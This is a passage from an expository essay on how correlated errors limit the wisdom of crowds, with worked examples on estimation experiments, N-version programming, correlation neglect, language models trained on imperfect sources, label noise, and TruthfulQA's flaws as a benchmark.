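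A small example shows how both results are possible. Three people guess 100, 130 and 160 when the truth is 100, so their average is 130. If each moves halfway towards that average, the guesses become 115, 130 and 145. The disagreement halves but the average stays at 130, much as in Zurich. If the most accurate person keeps their guess while the others move, the guesses become 100, 130 and 145, and the average falls to 125. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate people revised their guesses less, which gave them more influence without anybody having to identify them.

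If the person who guessed 160 is at the centre of the network and sticks to that guess, while the other two each move halfway towards it, the average rises to 145. With the most accurate person at the centre instead, it would fall to 115. A centralised group's accuracy therefore depends on who is at the centre, as it does when voters copy an opinion leader.

But centralisation can't be the whole explanation, because nobody was at the centre of the Zurich groups either. Those groups were small, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect, and people who revise for reasons unrelated to their accuracy will converge without learning anything. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people in total and concluded that the effect of a network's structure depends on how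 the estimates were distributed before people saw each other's.

That distribution can matter even if nobody knows whom to trust. Suppose five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400. The median is 30 and the average is 100. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the median becomes 65 and the average stays at 100. If the true number is 80, the median's error falls from 50 to 15, but if it is 30, the error rises from 0 to 35. In both cases, the median moved only because one very high guess had raised the average. Experimenters can therefore disagree about whether influence helped if one summarises the group by its median and another by its average.

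### Programs written in isolation

Keeping people apart does not make their errors independent. The best evidence comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several people write separate programs for the same task, a computer runs them all, and the majority's output is used. Airbus used a related design to control the slats and flaps of its A310, in which the system disconnected if two programs disagreed. The reliability that engineers expected from such designs depended on the programs failing independently.

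In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which had been debugged partly through an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

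Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when less than one such input would be expected in the million, and eight failed together on two inputs.

The students made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point used as the vertex can be either between the other two or at one end. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults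 involved two or more programs.

Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain this. In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of them. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to development conditions would do little to reduce such faults. The task itself seems to have been the common cause, as the shared question was for Ana and Ben.

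It would be wrong to conclude that voting was useless. From the published counts, we can work out how often at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Three programs, if failures were independent | 1 |
| Three programs, from the actual failures | 37 |

A vote among three programs would have been about 19 times as reliable as an average program, but with independent errors it would have been more than 600 times as reliable. No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a majority of all 27 would have been right on every one of the million inputs. Correlated errors did not keep the majority's accuracy below 100% here because, although some inputs were harder than others, none caused most of the programs to fail.

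An engineer who must guarantee that a reactor shuts down may still need the missing factor of about thirty. Knight and Leveson did not reject the method, but they recommended waiting for more evidence before using it where failures could kill people. They also noted that their programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, were tiny compared with most real systems.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people recognise and correct for dependence between estimates when they know exactly how it arose. They paid 188 people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each generated an independent and equally reliable estimate. Half of the participants saw all four estimates. The others saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

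Both groups had the same information, because anyone who sees A and the average of A and B can work out B. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. A's estimate is in every message, so averaging the messages gives A five eighths of the weight and each other computer one eighth. The result is about as reliable as an average of 2.3 independent estimates instead of four.

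In nine of the ten tasks, the second group's estimates differed significantly from the first group's, in the direction expected from double counting. In the example, the median answers were 8 and 9.1. Under the standard payment, the typical participant with overlapping messages scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 (no neglect) to 1 (full neglect), compared with 0.05 for those with separate messages, according to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix. But most participants either corrected for the overlap almost fully or ignored it almost fully.

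Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias. The bias disappeared when there were only two computers and one average, but returned when the researchers kept two computers and added redundant messages. The necessary calculation was no harder with those messages, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The bias fell substantially when participants alternated between separate and overlapping messages, which drew their attention to the difference. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can deal with the overlap once they notice it and think it through, but mostly fail to do so.

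Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told which sources copied from others. Five newspapers may carry the same story because five reporters checked it or because all five bought it from one agency. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people feedback about their performance on an IQ test and asked whether two signals had come from the same source. Participants generally underestimated how strongly identical signals point to a common source. They did so more when the signals were flattering, so people may be least likely to notice that they are counting the same evidence twice when they like that evidence.

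### When agreement should be a warning

In the Bonn experiment, people who ignored the correlation gave too much weight to one estimate but still tended to move in the right direction. *Too Good to Be True – Individual and Collective Decision-Making with Misleading Signals* (Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas, 2026) reports experiments in which full agreement is evidence for the opposite answer, so ignoring the correlation can move people in the wrong direction.

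The rules, which Fehrler and colleagues registered in 2020, are simple enough to calculate with. An urn is red or blue with equal probability. Three of its five balls have its own colour and two have the other. In the ordinary version, participants learn the colours of three random draws, with each ball going back before the next. In the misleading version, a red urn behaves the same way only half of the time, and otherwise all three signals are blue. (For some participants, the colours are swapped.)

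| Blue signals out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a blue urn, ordinary version | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Probability of a blue urn, misleading version | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

In the misleading version, three blue signals make a red urn more likely, because a red urn produces them 53% of the time and a blue one only 22% of the time. A mix of signals, even with only one blue, makes a blue urn more likely, because a red urn produces mixed signals less often. The best strategy is therefore to answer blue after one or two blue signals and red after none or three. This is right 68% of the time, slightly more than the 65% possible in the ordinary version. Always following the majority of the signals is right only 49% of the time, slightly less than guessing at random.

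Some participants saw all three signals and decided alone. Others worked in groups of three, where each member saw one signal and could report its colour to the group before voting. The plan was to have 100 people in each individual version and 100 groups in each group version. Participants performed poorly, and groups were about as accurate as individuals. In Sasahara and colleagues' summary, people and small groups often treat correlated signals as independent. A group that pools its signals honestly has the same evidence as a person who sees all three, but its members still have to interpret that evidence, and voting will not correct a mistake that all three make.

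Fehrler and colleagues found that groups with conflicting interests tended to be more honest when signals could be misleading than in the ordinary version of the experiment. In these groups, two members earned more for being right about one colour than about the other, which can give the third member a reason to conceal a signal. Game theory predicts that honesty need not hurt the third member when signals may mislead, because a false report might then push the group in either direction.

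### The choice of questions

None of these experiments measures how often majorities are wrong in the world, because the researchers chose the questions. Koriat deliberately included questions that most people get wrong. Simmons and colleagues moved the point spreads against the favourites; with fair spreads, the fans would have had the same intuition, but it would not have hurt their results. Fehrler and colleagues included misleading signals in a quarter of the rounds. These choices were reasonable for studying how people behave on such questions, but they also determined how often the crowd faced them.

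The share of misleading questions in a quiz limits how well a crowd can score, so the same very large crowd could score 95% on one person's quiz and 50% on another's.

Random questions solve this problem only if they come from the right population. Knight and Leveson drew their million inputs at random, but from a generator they had written for the task. They estimated that the inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation, assuming one unusual radar event every ten minutes. The students who confused angles with cosines wrote programs that failed only in borderline cases. A generator that produced more of these cases would have made the programs look less reliable, and perhaps more alike in their failures. A hospital could get a more realistic estimate by drawing cases at random from a year's patients, having several doctors judge each one alone, and counting the cases that most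 of them got wrong. The result would hold for that hospital's patients and doctors, but it would miss any case in which the doctors made the same mistake as the final diagnosis used to grade them.

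## Controlled training on many imperfect sources

When a small model learns from many sources of known skill, the mathematics of training already predicts much of the outcome.

### How training produces a poll

Suppose *k* sources answer questions, and source *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). To build the training data, a researcher repeatedly draws a question, picks one of the sources at random, each with the same probability, and records its answer. With unlimited data, the share of answer *y* among the recorded answers to *x* is the mixture

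*M*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

The model assigns a probability *g*(*y*|*x*) to each possible answer. Its loss on a recorded answer is −log *g*(*y*|*x*), which is small when the model gave that answer a high probability. The average loss over the recorded answers to a question is the cross-entropy, −Σ *M*(*y*) log *g*(*y*). The developer adjusts the model to minimize it.

The best choice is *g* = *M*. Any other *g* increases the loss by Σ *M*(*y*) log(*M*(*y*)/*g*(*y*)). Because log *u* is never more than *u* − 1, this increase is at least Σ (*M*(*y*) − *g*(*y*)), which is zero since both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

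Training therefore does not reward a model for giving the right answer a higher probability than its share of the recorded answers. Suppose 40% of the recorded answers are right and six wrong answers get 10% each. A model that copies these shares has a loss of 1.75 (with natural logarithms). A model that puts 90% on the right answer and divides the rest evenly among the wrong ones has a loss of 2.50, although it would score far higher on a quiz.

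Now let *r*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if *y* is the right answer to *x* and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score of a source is the sum, over all questions and answers, of the probability of the question times *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) times *r*(*x*, *y*). This is linear in the source's distribution, so averaging the distributions averages the scores:

score of the mixture = (1/*k*) Σ score of source *i* ≤ score of the best source.

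A model that samples at temperature 1 therefore scores the same as the average source, and it equals the best source only if all are equally good. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any reward, including the value of a chess move. More data can't help, because the result already assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data.

### Lowering the temperature

In the usual formula, a model at temperature τ gives answer *y* with probability proportional to *M*(*y*)^(1/τ). An answer that is four times as likely as another at temperature 1 is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and 256 times as likely at 0.25. As τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the mode, the most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit. If each source has one fixed answer to a question, *M*(*y*) is the share of sources that give *y*, so the mode is the plurality winner and the plurality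 theorem applies.

The table shows how often a model that has learned the mixture of sources gives the right answer to two questions, each of which 40% of the sources answer correctly. On the first question, six wrong answers get 10% each. On the second, 45% of the sources share a misconception, and three other wrong answers get 5% each.

| Temperature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
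| Scattered wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.98 | >0.99 | 1 |
| One misconception at 45% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0 |

On questions involving the misconception, a temperature of 0.5 helps slightly because it suppresses the three rare answers while the top two remain almost equally likely. At lower temperatures, the misconception becomes the dominant answer. On a test that mixes the two kinds of question, a temperature near 0 beats temperature 1 unless at least 60% of the questions involve the misconception.

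A mixture of sources can give a different result from a vote among them when each source's answers vary. Suppose one source gives the right answer 45% of the time and wrong answer A 55% of the time, and another gives the right answer 45% of the time and wrong answer B 55% of the time. If each source's most frequent answer counted as its vote, A and B would tie. In an equal mixture, the right answer has 45% and A and B have 27.5% each, so the most common answer is right even though each source gives a wrong answer more often.

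By the same reasoning, a model trained on a single source can outperform it. Zhang and colleagues consider a source that usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. If it makes a new random choice each time the question comes up, its mistakes are spread across different answers, and its most common answer is the best one. But a person who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will repeat the same mistake each time they are asked.

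### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. From about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023, they made three selections, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a separate 50-million-parameter network on each selection to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The networks received no rules, no view of the board and no player ratings.

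Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. They surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources.

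To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games of the weakest players' network. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate only from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions it added more than five percentage points. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder in different ways, so that the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

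Even at the low temperature, the network played Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature 1. The players' most common move was therefore often not the best one. Pooling their moves can still be useful, because avoiding terrible moves is enough to win many chess games.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its sources were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes. But players rated 1500 may fall short of those rated 2000 because of shared gaps in their understanding rather than random mistakes, and no vote among them would fill those gaps.

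Their measure of diversity is the entropy of the moves that people chose in a position, divided by its largest possible value:

diversity = −Σ *q*(*y*) log₂ *q*(*y*) / log₂ *L*,

where *q*(*y*) is the share of players who chose move *y*, and *L* is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. They averaged it over roughly 3,000 positions per selection, each with more than 100 recorded moves. As they expected, diversity was highest among players rated up to 1000 and lowest among those rated up to 1500.

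This agrees with their explanation but is weak evidence for it. Entropy doesn't depend on which move is good. In the question with six wrong answers at 10% each, if one of those six were correct instead, the entropy would stay the same but the mode would be wrong. Variety among equally good openings also counts as diversity, although there are no errors for voting to correct. And most middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so the measure covers mainly openings and endgames.

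The third network may instead have failed because a network of this size can't play much above 1500 without seeing the board. Both successful networks ended up near that level. If so, the third would have failed even with very diverse sources. Separating the two explanations would require varying how much the sources' mistakes differ while keeping their skill the same.

Zhang and colleagues also report that lower temperatures improved the answers of several existing language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, to reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. This result is consistent with transcendence but can't establish it, because nobody can grade these models' sources.

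### Fictional facts with independent errors

With simulated sources, researchers can set skill and overlap separately. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a real knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a person and a country. They kept its structure but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no existing model could already know the facts.

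Each simulated source received its own copy of the graph. In the experiment on what Abreu and colleagues call *skill denoising*, every link in a copy had the same probability of being correct. Each incorrect link had one of its two things randomly replaced with another of the same type, for example one country with another. Each source then generated paragraphs of simple sentences from its own graph, including the errors. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs and had it complete the facts.

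With 100 sources, each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer (greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature near 0). At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source. The chess networks gained a few hundred rating points, but here the model was correct roughly four times as often as any of its sources.

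We can compare this with an ideal vote, in which each source is right with probability 0.2 and no two sources give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins if at least two sources give it, and ties with every wrong answer if only one does.

| Sources | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ideal vote | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.93 | >0.99 |

With few sources, each false belief is almost as common as the truth, so a low temperature does little to favor the truth. The model trained on 100 sources does worse than the ideal vote because it has to learn the votes from text, and because wrong answers can coincide by chance when there are few things of the same type.

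This success depends on errors being random and independent across sources. Abreu and colleagues drew each source's false beliefs separately, so no misconception could become common. If 25% of the sources had shared one false belief about a fact, that belief would have beaten the correct answer, which had 20%. The experiment therefore shows that a trained model can act as a vote among its sources, and that such a vote can succeed even when the sources are very weak. It can't show how often real writers' errors are scattered enough for this to work.

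### Sources who write about what they know

Abreu and colleagues point out that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so they consider a second way to beat the sources, *skill selection*, which relies on experts writing more about their own subjects than other people do. The earlier proof that sampling can't beat the best source assumed that every source is equally likely to answer every question. Without that assumption, a model can beat all its sources even at temperature 1.

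Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and the reverse is true of a doctor. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each scores 60%, and so does a model trained on equal numbers of their answers in each field. If each instead writes 90% of the training answers in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%.

A theorem by Abreu and colleagues gives a condition that two sources, *a* and *b*, must meet for this to work. Let *r*ₐ(*x*) be the expected score of *a* on question *x*, and let *g*ₐ(*x*) be the share of the answers to *x* that *a* wrote, so that *g*ₐ + *g*_b = 1. At temperature 1, the model's score on *x* is *g*ₐ*r*ₐ + *g*_b*r*_b. It therefore beats *a* on average if the mean of *g*_b(*r*_b − *r*ₐ) over the test questions is positive, and it beats *b* if the mean of *g*ₐ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) is positive. If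 both are positive, so is their sum:

mean of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b) > 0.

In words, each source must tend to write more than the other on the questions where it is better.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose *a* is right on 90% of legal questions and 60% of medical ones, and *b* on 30% and 70%. If *a* writes 90% of the legal answers and half of the medical ones, the mean is 0.24, which satisfies the inequality. But the model scores 74.5%, slightly less than the 75% *a* scores alone. To guarantee success, we have to check the two inequalities separately.

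For their experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 fields and gave each source a different accuracy *s* in each field. Overall, a source knew either 1% or 10% of the graph. It wrote down a fact from a given field with probability

α*s* + (1 − α).

At α = 1, a source writes about a field only as often as it is right about that field, and at α = 0 it writes about everything. When α was between 0.8 and 1, the model's accuracy rose with α and approached 100% with enough sources.

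Abreu and colleagues conclude that selection can work where people share misconceptions. But if the false facts in these runs were random for each source, as in the denoising runs, the sources didn't share any particular misconception, and voting would have helped too. We can use the formula to calculate the effect of a misconception that people do share. Suppose ten specialists are right about a topic 90% of the time, while ninety laypeople are right 10% of the time and hold one particular misconception 80% of the time. All other errors are scattered.

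| α | Chance that a specialist writes | Chance that a layperson writes | Mentions of the right answer | Mentions of the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.145 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 10.8 | 20.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 18.0 | 72.0 |

If everyone wrote, the misconception would win by four to one. If people wrote in proportion to their knowledge, the right answer would win narrowly. But at α = 0.95, the misconception is ahead even though a layperson writes less than a sixth as often as a specialist, because there are so many more laypeople. So selection can overcome a shared misconception, but in this example only if laypeople write far less often than specialists.

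### Answers that no source knows

A third possibility, which has little to do with voting, is that a model combines facts from different sources. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalization*. Suppose one source states that Mira Tol founded a certain company, and another states that she was born in Kesh. Neither gives the birthplace of the company's founder, so polling them would produce no informed answer. A model that has learned both facts might combine them to answer the question.

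The test used sources who each knew one part of the graph and wrote nothing false. Training also included 80,000 examples of combined facts in which one source knew both halves. When the model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, then had to combine facts from different sources, it was right 34% of the time. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most frequent answer of the right type, were right at most 20% of the time. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

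The model almost always got the separate facts right, so the difficulty lay in combining them. When it could name the founder before giving the birthplace, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out this intermediate step turns the problem back into skill selection, since each of the two facts is available from some source.

This can produce knowledge that no source contained, which a vote cannot do, but it depends on the separate facts being right. If a model recalled each fact correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would get both halves of a combined fact right only 64% of the time. A shared misconception about who founded the company could also lead the model to a wrong birthplace that no source stated.

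### Wrong labels in image classification

Researchers have tested the same mechanism for longer in image classifiers. A classifier learns from images with labels such as "cat" or "truck", and some of the labels are wrong. Each label is in effect a vote on what images of that kind show.

In an early experiment, reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on a mix of correctly and randomly labelled images. A network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised more than 90% of the digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Another network, trained with 10 random labels for every correct one, was right on 85% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as birds and trucks.

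Counting the votes makes this less surprising. Among 101 labels for a digit, one is correct by design, and about ten of the 100 random ones are correct by chance. The right label has about 11 of the 101 votes (10.9%), and each of the nine wrong labels has about 10 (9.9%). The right label is still the most common, even though about 89% of the labels are wrong.

Training finds this small lead because it averages over many images. Each label pushes the network towards the class it names. The random labels push about equally towards all ten classes, so their effects nearly cancel, leaving a push towards the right class. Rolnick and colleagues found evidence that supports this account, since networks tolerated more noise when each training step averaged over more images. More noise also required more data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there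 were 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

In most of these experiments, one image appeared many times with different labels. When Rolnick and colleagues put each random label on a new image instead, the results were essentially the same. So the network pools labels across images that look alike, much as a language model has to pool statements that express the same claim in different words.

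They also made the errors less uniform. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, they gradually shifted the wrong labels towards particular classes until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two labels were almost equally common. The experiment stopped when they were equal, so it didn't test what happens when a wrong label is more common than the right one.

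*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when label errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. The limit is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) confirmed in simulations that accuracy falls abruptly at these limits, beyond which every wrong label is more common than the right one.

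Zhu and colleagues also allow the noise to differ from image to image. If every image has exactly one right label, a learner that treats all labels as correct can approach perfect accuracy exactly when the right label is more likely than any other on every image. If a wrong label is the most likely one on a share ε of the images, no method that sees only the noisy labels can rule out an additional error of ε(*K* − 1)/*K*. As with the ceiling on a crowd's accuracy, more labels of the same kind can't remove this error.

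Labeling errors change the majority label more easily when images are ambiguous. Suppose 55% of the blurry pictures of a certain kind show cats and 45% show dogs. If people label every dog correctly but call 20% of the cats dogs, "cat" gets 44% of the labels and "dog" gets 56%. A classifier that follows the majority will answer "dog" and be right 45% of the time instead of 55%, although only 11% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove that only uniform noise leaves the best answer unchanged for every possible set of images.

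### How much structured errors cost

Human labelling errors often follow patterns. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that some items are harder to classify than others and that some annotators are consistently less reliable. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a drop in test accuracy of up to about 20% when 20% of labels are wrong and the errors favour a specific class, whereas robust models tolerate uniform errors.

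Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two kinds of labelling error in text classification. They trained a model to read a message and choose among named options, such as the department that should deal with it. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. They replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, either at random or always with the option that the model was most likely to confuse with the right one.

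| Labels replaced | Accuracy on clean test items |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 20%, with the confusable option | 79.4% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |

Concentrated errors did more than twice as much damage as the same number of random ones. The figures for replaced labels come from one training run each, and Khan and Misri used the test items to decide which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the difference. They didn't test whether a fixed wrong option that is easy to tell from the right one would do as much damage.

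This loss occurred even though, with 20% of labels replaced, the right label still outnumbered the confusable option by about four to one. An ideal poll would have lost nothing on clear cases, but a real model has a limited number of examples, some of them ambiguous. A simpler classifier, based on counts of words and letter sequences, lost 35.1 points when 40% of the labels named the confusable option and 19.5 when 40% were random. A shared misconception can therefore do considerable harm before it becomes the most popular answer.

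Errors in human labels can also do fairly little harm. CIFAR-10N contains human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and 40.2% of the labels in its worst set are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a wrong label was the most likely one for at most about 4% of the images. They trained a simple classifier on the labels in that set, using visual features that another network had learned without labels, and it was right on 95.7% of the test images. The 4% estimate is rough because they inferred the probabilities from the predictions of trained classifiers. Still, it suggests that the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to how well a pool will do.

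Not every network pools its labels in this way. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images after 40% of the labels in some classes were switched to a partner class, for example from truck to automobile. After 40 passes through the data, the networks reproduced at least 99.3% of the wrong labels in a sample of their training images. A vote among similar images would have corrected these labels, because 60% of the trucks were still labelled correctly. But a large network can memorise the label of each image, which amounts to treating each image as a separate question with only one voter.

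Those figures are for images the networks had already seen, but memorising can also reduce accuracy on new ones. Zhu and colleagues found that a network trained entirely on noisy labels became less accurate on new images as the noise increased, while the accuracy of the simple classifier with fixed features hardly changed. A simple classifier can't fit each mistake individually, so it has to follow the most common label among similar images. By the same reasoning, a language model that has memorised a web page and seen few other statements on the subject might repeat an error from that page, even at a temperature near 0.

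## Popular misconceptions in the answers of deployed language models

A language model that answered like a vote among the writers of its training text would repeat their popular misconceptions, most reliably at a temperature near 0. To test whether real models do this, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics. When they asked GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. They call this an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is likely in the text a model learned from.

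### The test in 2021

Lin and colleagues chose questions that were hard for GPT-3. They tested a first batch on it, discarded the ones it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them first. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a model repeats misconceptions in ordinary use.

An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. For this reason they also recorded whether answers were informative.

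| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with the most helpful instructions | 58% | 21% |
| One human participant | 94% | 87% |

Nearly two thirds of GPT-3's truthful answers were thus evasive or beside the point. The human score of 94% came from a participant who could search the internet and had about two minutes per question. A vote among people answering from memory might have done much worse.

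Most surprisingly, larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 said that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck. This makes sense if larger models more closely reproduce the mix of things people write. A small model may not have learned the superstition.

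Lin and colleagues tested whether larger models did worse because of how the questions were phrased. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. These results are good evidence that phrasing wasn't the main problem. They are less direct evidence of a vote, because Lin and colleagues inferred which answers were common in the training text rather than counting them.

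### Later scores and their flaws

According to Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the models with the best TruthfulQA scores by early 2025 were often the most capable ones. They used a new version of the test that pairs one right answer with one wrong one, and they think Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to human performance on it. Scores also seemed to rise with size among recent base models, which are trained only to predict text. Lin, Chua and Evans were unsure whether this trend holds for the original task, in which models write their own answers.

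Models have become far more capable since then, but a higher score on this test would be hard to interpret, because a model can do well without reading the questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and its options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong.

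Offering only two answers prevents that trick but not others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it picked the right answer in 83% of the other half. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports 68.9% accuracy for a simple formula that uses only six features of style, such as length and hedging. Most of the signal comes from negation, since a quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones.

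Although a shortcut exists, models may not use it when they can see the question. Lin, Chua and Evans argue that they mostly don't, because nearly all models did better with two options than with the original five or six, and the extra options should have helped a model that was looking for the odd one out. This argument seems weak, since guessing alone scores 50% with two options and about 20% or less with five or six. *Judging by the Cover* describes a better check, which removed pairs of answers until the six features picked the right one only 52.2% of the time. On the 476 pairs that remained, 14 open-weight models ranked in nearly the same order as before. So the shortcuts probably don't explain why some models beat others, but they could still have raised every model's score.

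Multiple choice also makes questions easier by showing the model the correct answer among the options. Chandak and colleagues compared a model's multiple-choice results on hard mathematics problems with the answers it wrote when it saw no options. The two often disagreed, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it could not otherwise solve. A model that recognises the truth when it is listed next to a misconception might still give the misconception when asked without options.

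The answer key is also imperfect. When Lin and colleagues had an outsider choose between a true and a false answer to 100 of their questions, the outsider disagreed with the key on 7%. The human participant's score of 94% reflects disagreement with the key on 6% of answers. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes, but a model that scores well above 94% may just be matching the key unusually closely. A few answers also go out of date, such as the date of the most recent pandemic.

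A model could match TruthfulQA's answer key because the key was in its training data. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that developers often report TruthfulQA scores, so they have a reason to care about this test. Lin, Chua and Evans mention that developers may later train models to do well on it or on questions inspired by it. A model that had memorised all 817 answers would get a perfect score but might still repeat misconceptions the test doesn't cover.

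New questions help with this until they leak too. *Judging by the Cover* introduces 131 of them, on misconceptions where the false answer has the style that usually goes with truth, and uses them to test classifiers trained to tell true answers from false ones. A classifier built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B got 26.7% right after training on the original pairs, far worse than guessing, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned ones. It had apparently learned the style of true answers. These are small classifiers, not chatbots, so the result is more a warning about training on TruthfulQA than a measurement of today's leading models.

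*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) extends the test to languages other than English. Models handled questions of universal knowledge better than questions whose answers depend on place or time. This may be because fewer people write about local matters, so people have fewer chances to correct mistakes about them.

### Why a corpus is not a poll

Unlike a poll, a corpus (the text that developers collect to train a model) doesn't count each person once or record their answers to a chosen question.

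The most common answer in a model's training text may not be the most common belief, because people write for many reasons other than to state their beliefs. One of GPT-3's answers was that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. Probably very few people believe this, but many have written about the laws. Similarly, hardly anyone bothers to write that breaking a mirror has no effect on your luck.

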